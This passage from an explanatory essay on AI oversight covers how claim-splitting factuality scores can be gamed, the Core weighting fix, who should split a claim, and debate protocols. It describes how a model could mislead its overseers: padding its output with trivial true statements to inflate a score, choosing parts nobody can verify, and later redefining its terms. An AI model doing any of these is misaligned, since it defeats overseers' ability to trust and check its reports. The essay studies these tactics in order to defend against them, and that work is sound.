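GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 28 points higher with trivial statements than Mistral did with normal biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, perhaps because a model has to generate a true statement before it can repeat one.

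Core, the proposed fix, selects which parts count before anyone checks them. It never keeps two parts if one entails the other, which removes repetition. When parts compete, it favors the more informative ones, with a weight of

weight = −log P(part given generic facts)

The generic facts are statements true of almost anyone in the category, such as "this person exists". A part with a probability of 0.99 given those facts has a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3. Core drops any part that follows from the generic facts. It lowers the score of normal biographies by only about four points, but Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it stops every way of gaming the score.

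Rejecting a text if any part is false stops a model from offsetting a false claim with trivial true ones, but the rule is more likely to wrongly reject an entirely true text if it is long. A score that allows such offsetting is most at risk when developers train a model to raise it, because the model may learn to add trivial statements even if no one intends it.

### Who does the splitting

The model that made the claim usually has the most information about the subject and can split the claim easily. It also has the most opportunity to mislead, by dropping a link between the parts, padding the list or choosing parts that nobody can judge. Checking that the split is faithful catches a dropped link but not parts that nobody can judge, as the example with prime numbers shows. Prover-estimator debate lets the model split its own claim but discourages obscure parts, because the estimator can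 give a low probability to a claim whose parts it can't verify.

An overseer who splits the claim has no reason to hide anything. The overseer also knows which conclusions they drew from the wording and can add those as parts. But an expert's reasons may depend on concepts the overseer lacks, so the overseer's split may be much longer than the expert's or miss the point that matters. Using a smaller, trusted model to split the claim has the same drawback, and small models also tend to make splitting errors.

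An opposing model has an incentive to find the weakest part, and may know enough to do so. In the debates that Barnes and Christiano ran, either side could choose which part to pursue in exchange for a small score penalty, which was meant to stop a dishonest debater from asking the same question forever. But an opponent can mislead too, for example by insisting that a long, honest argument must contain an error. If the opponent is a copy of the first model, the two may also share blind spots. The paired agents that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested often failed together.

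A model that makes a claim may later redefine its terms, no matter who splits the claim. Barnes and Christiano address this by saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy, which has no record of which part the debate went on to examine. An overseer could similarly ask a saved copy of the coding agent what "fixed" means before choosing what to check. If the copy answers that memory use stays flat for 24 hours, the agent can't later change that to one hour.
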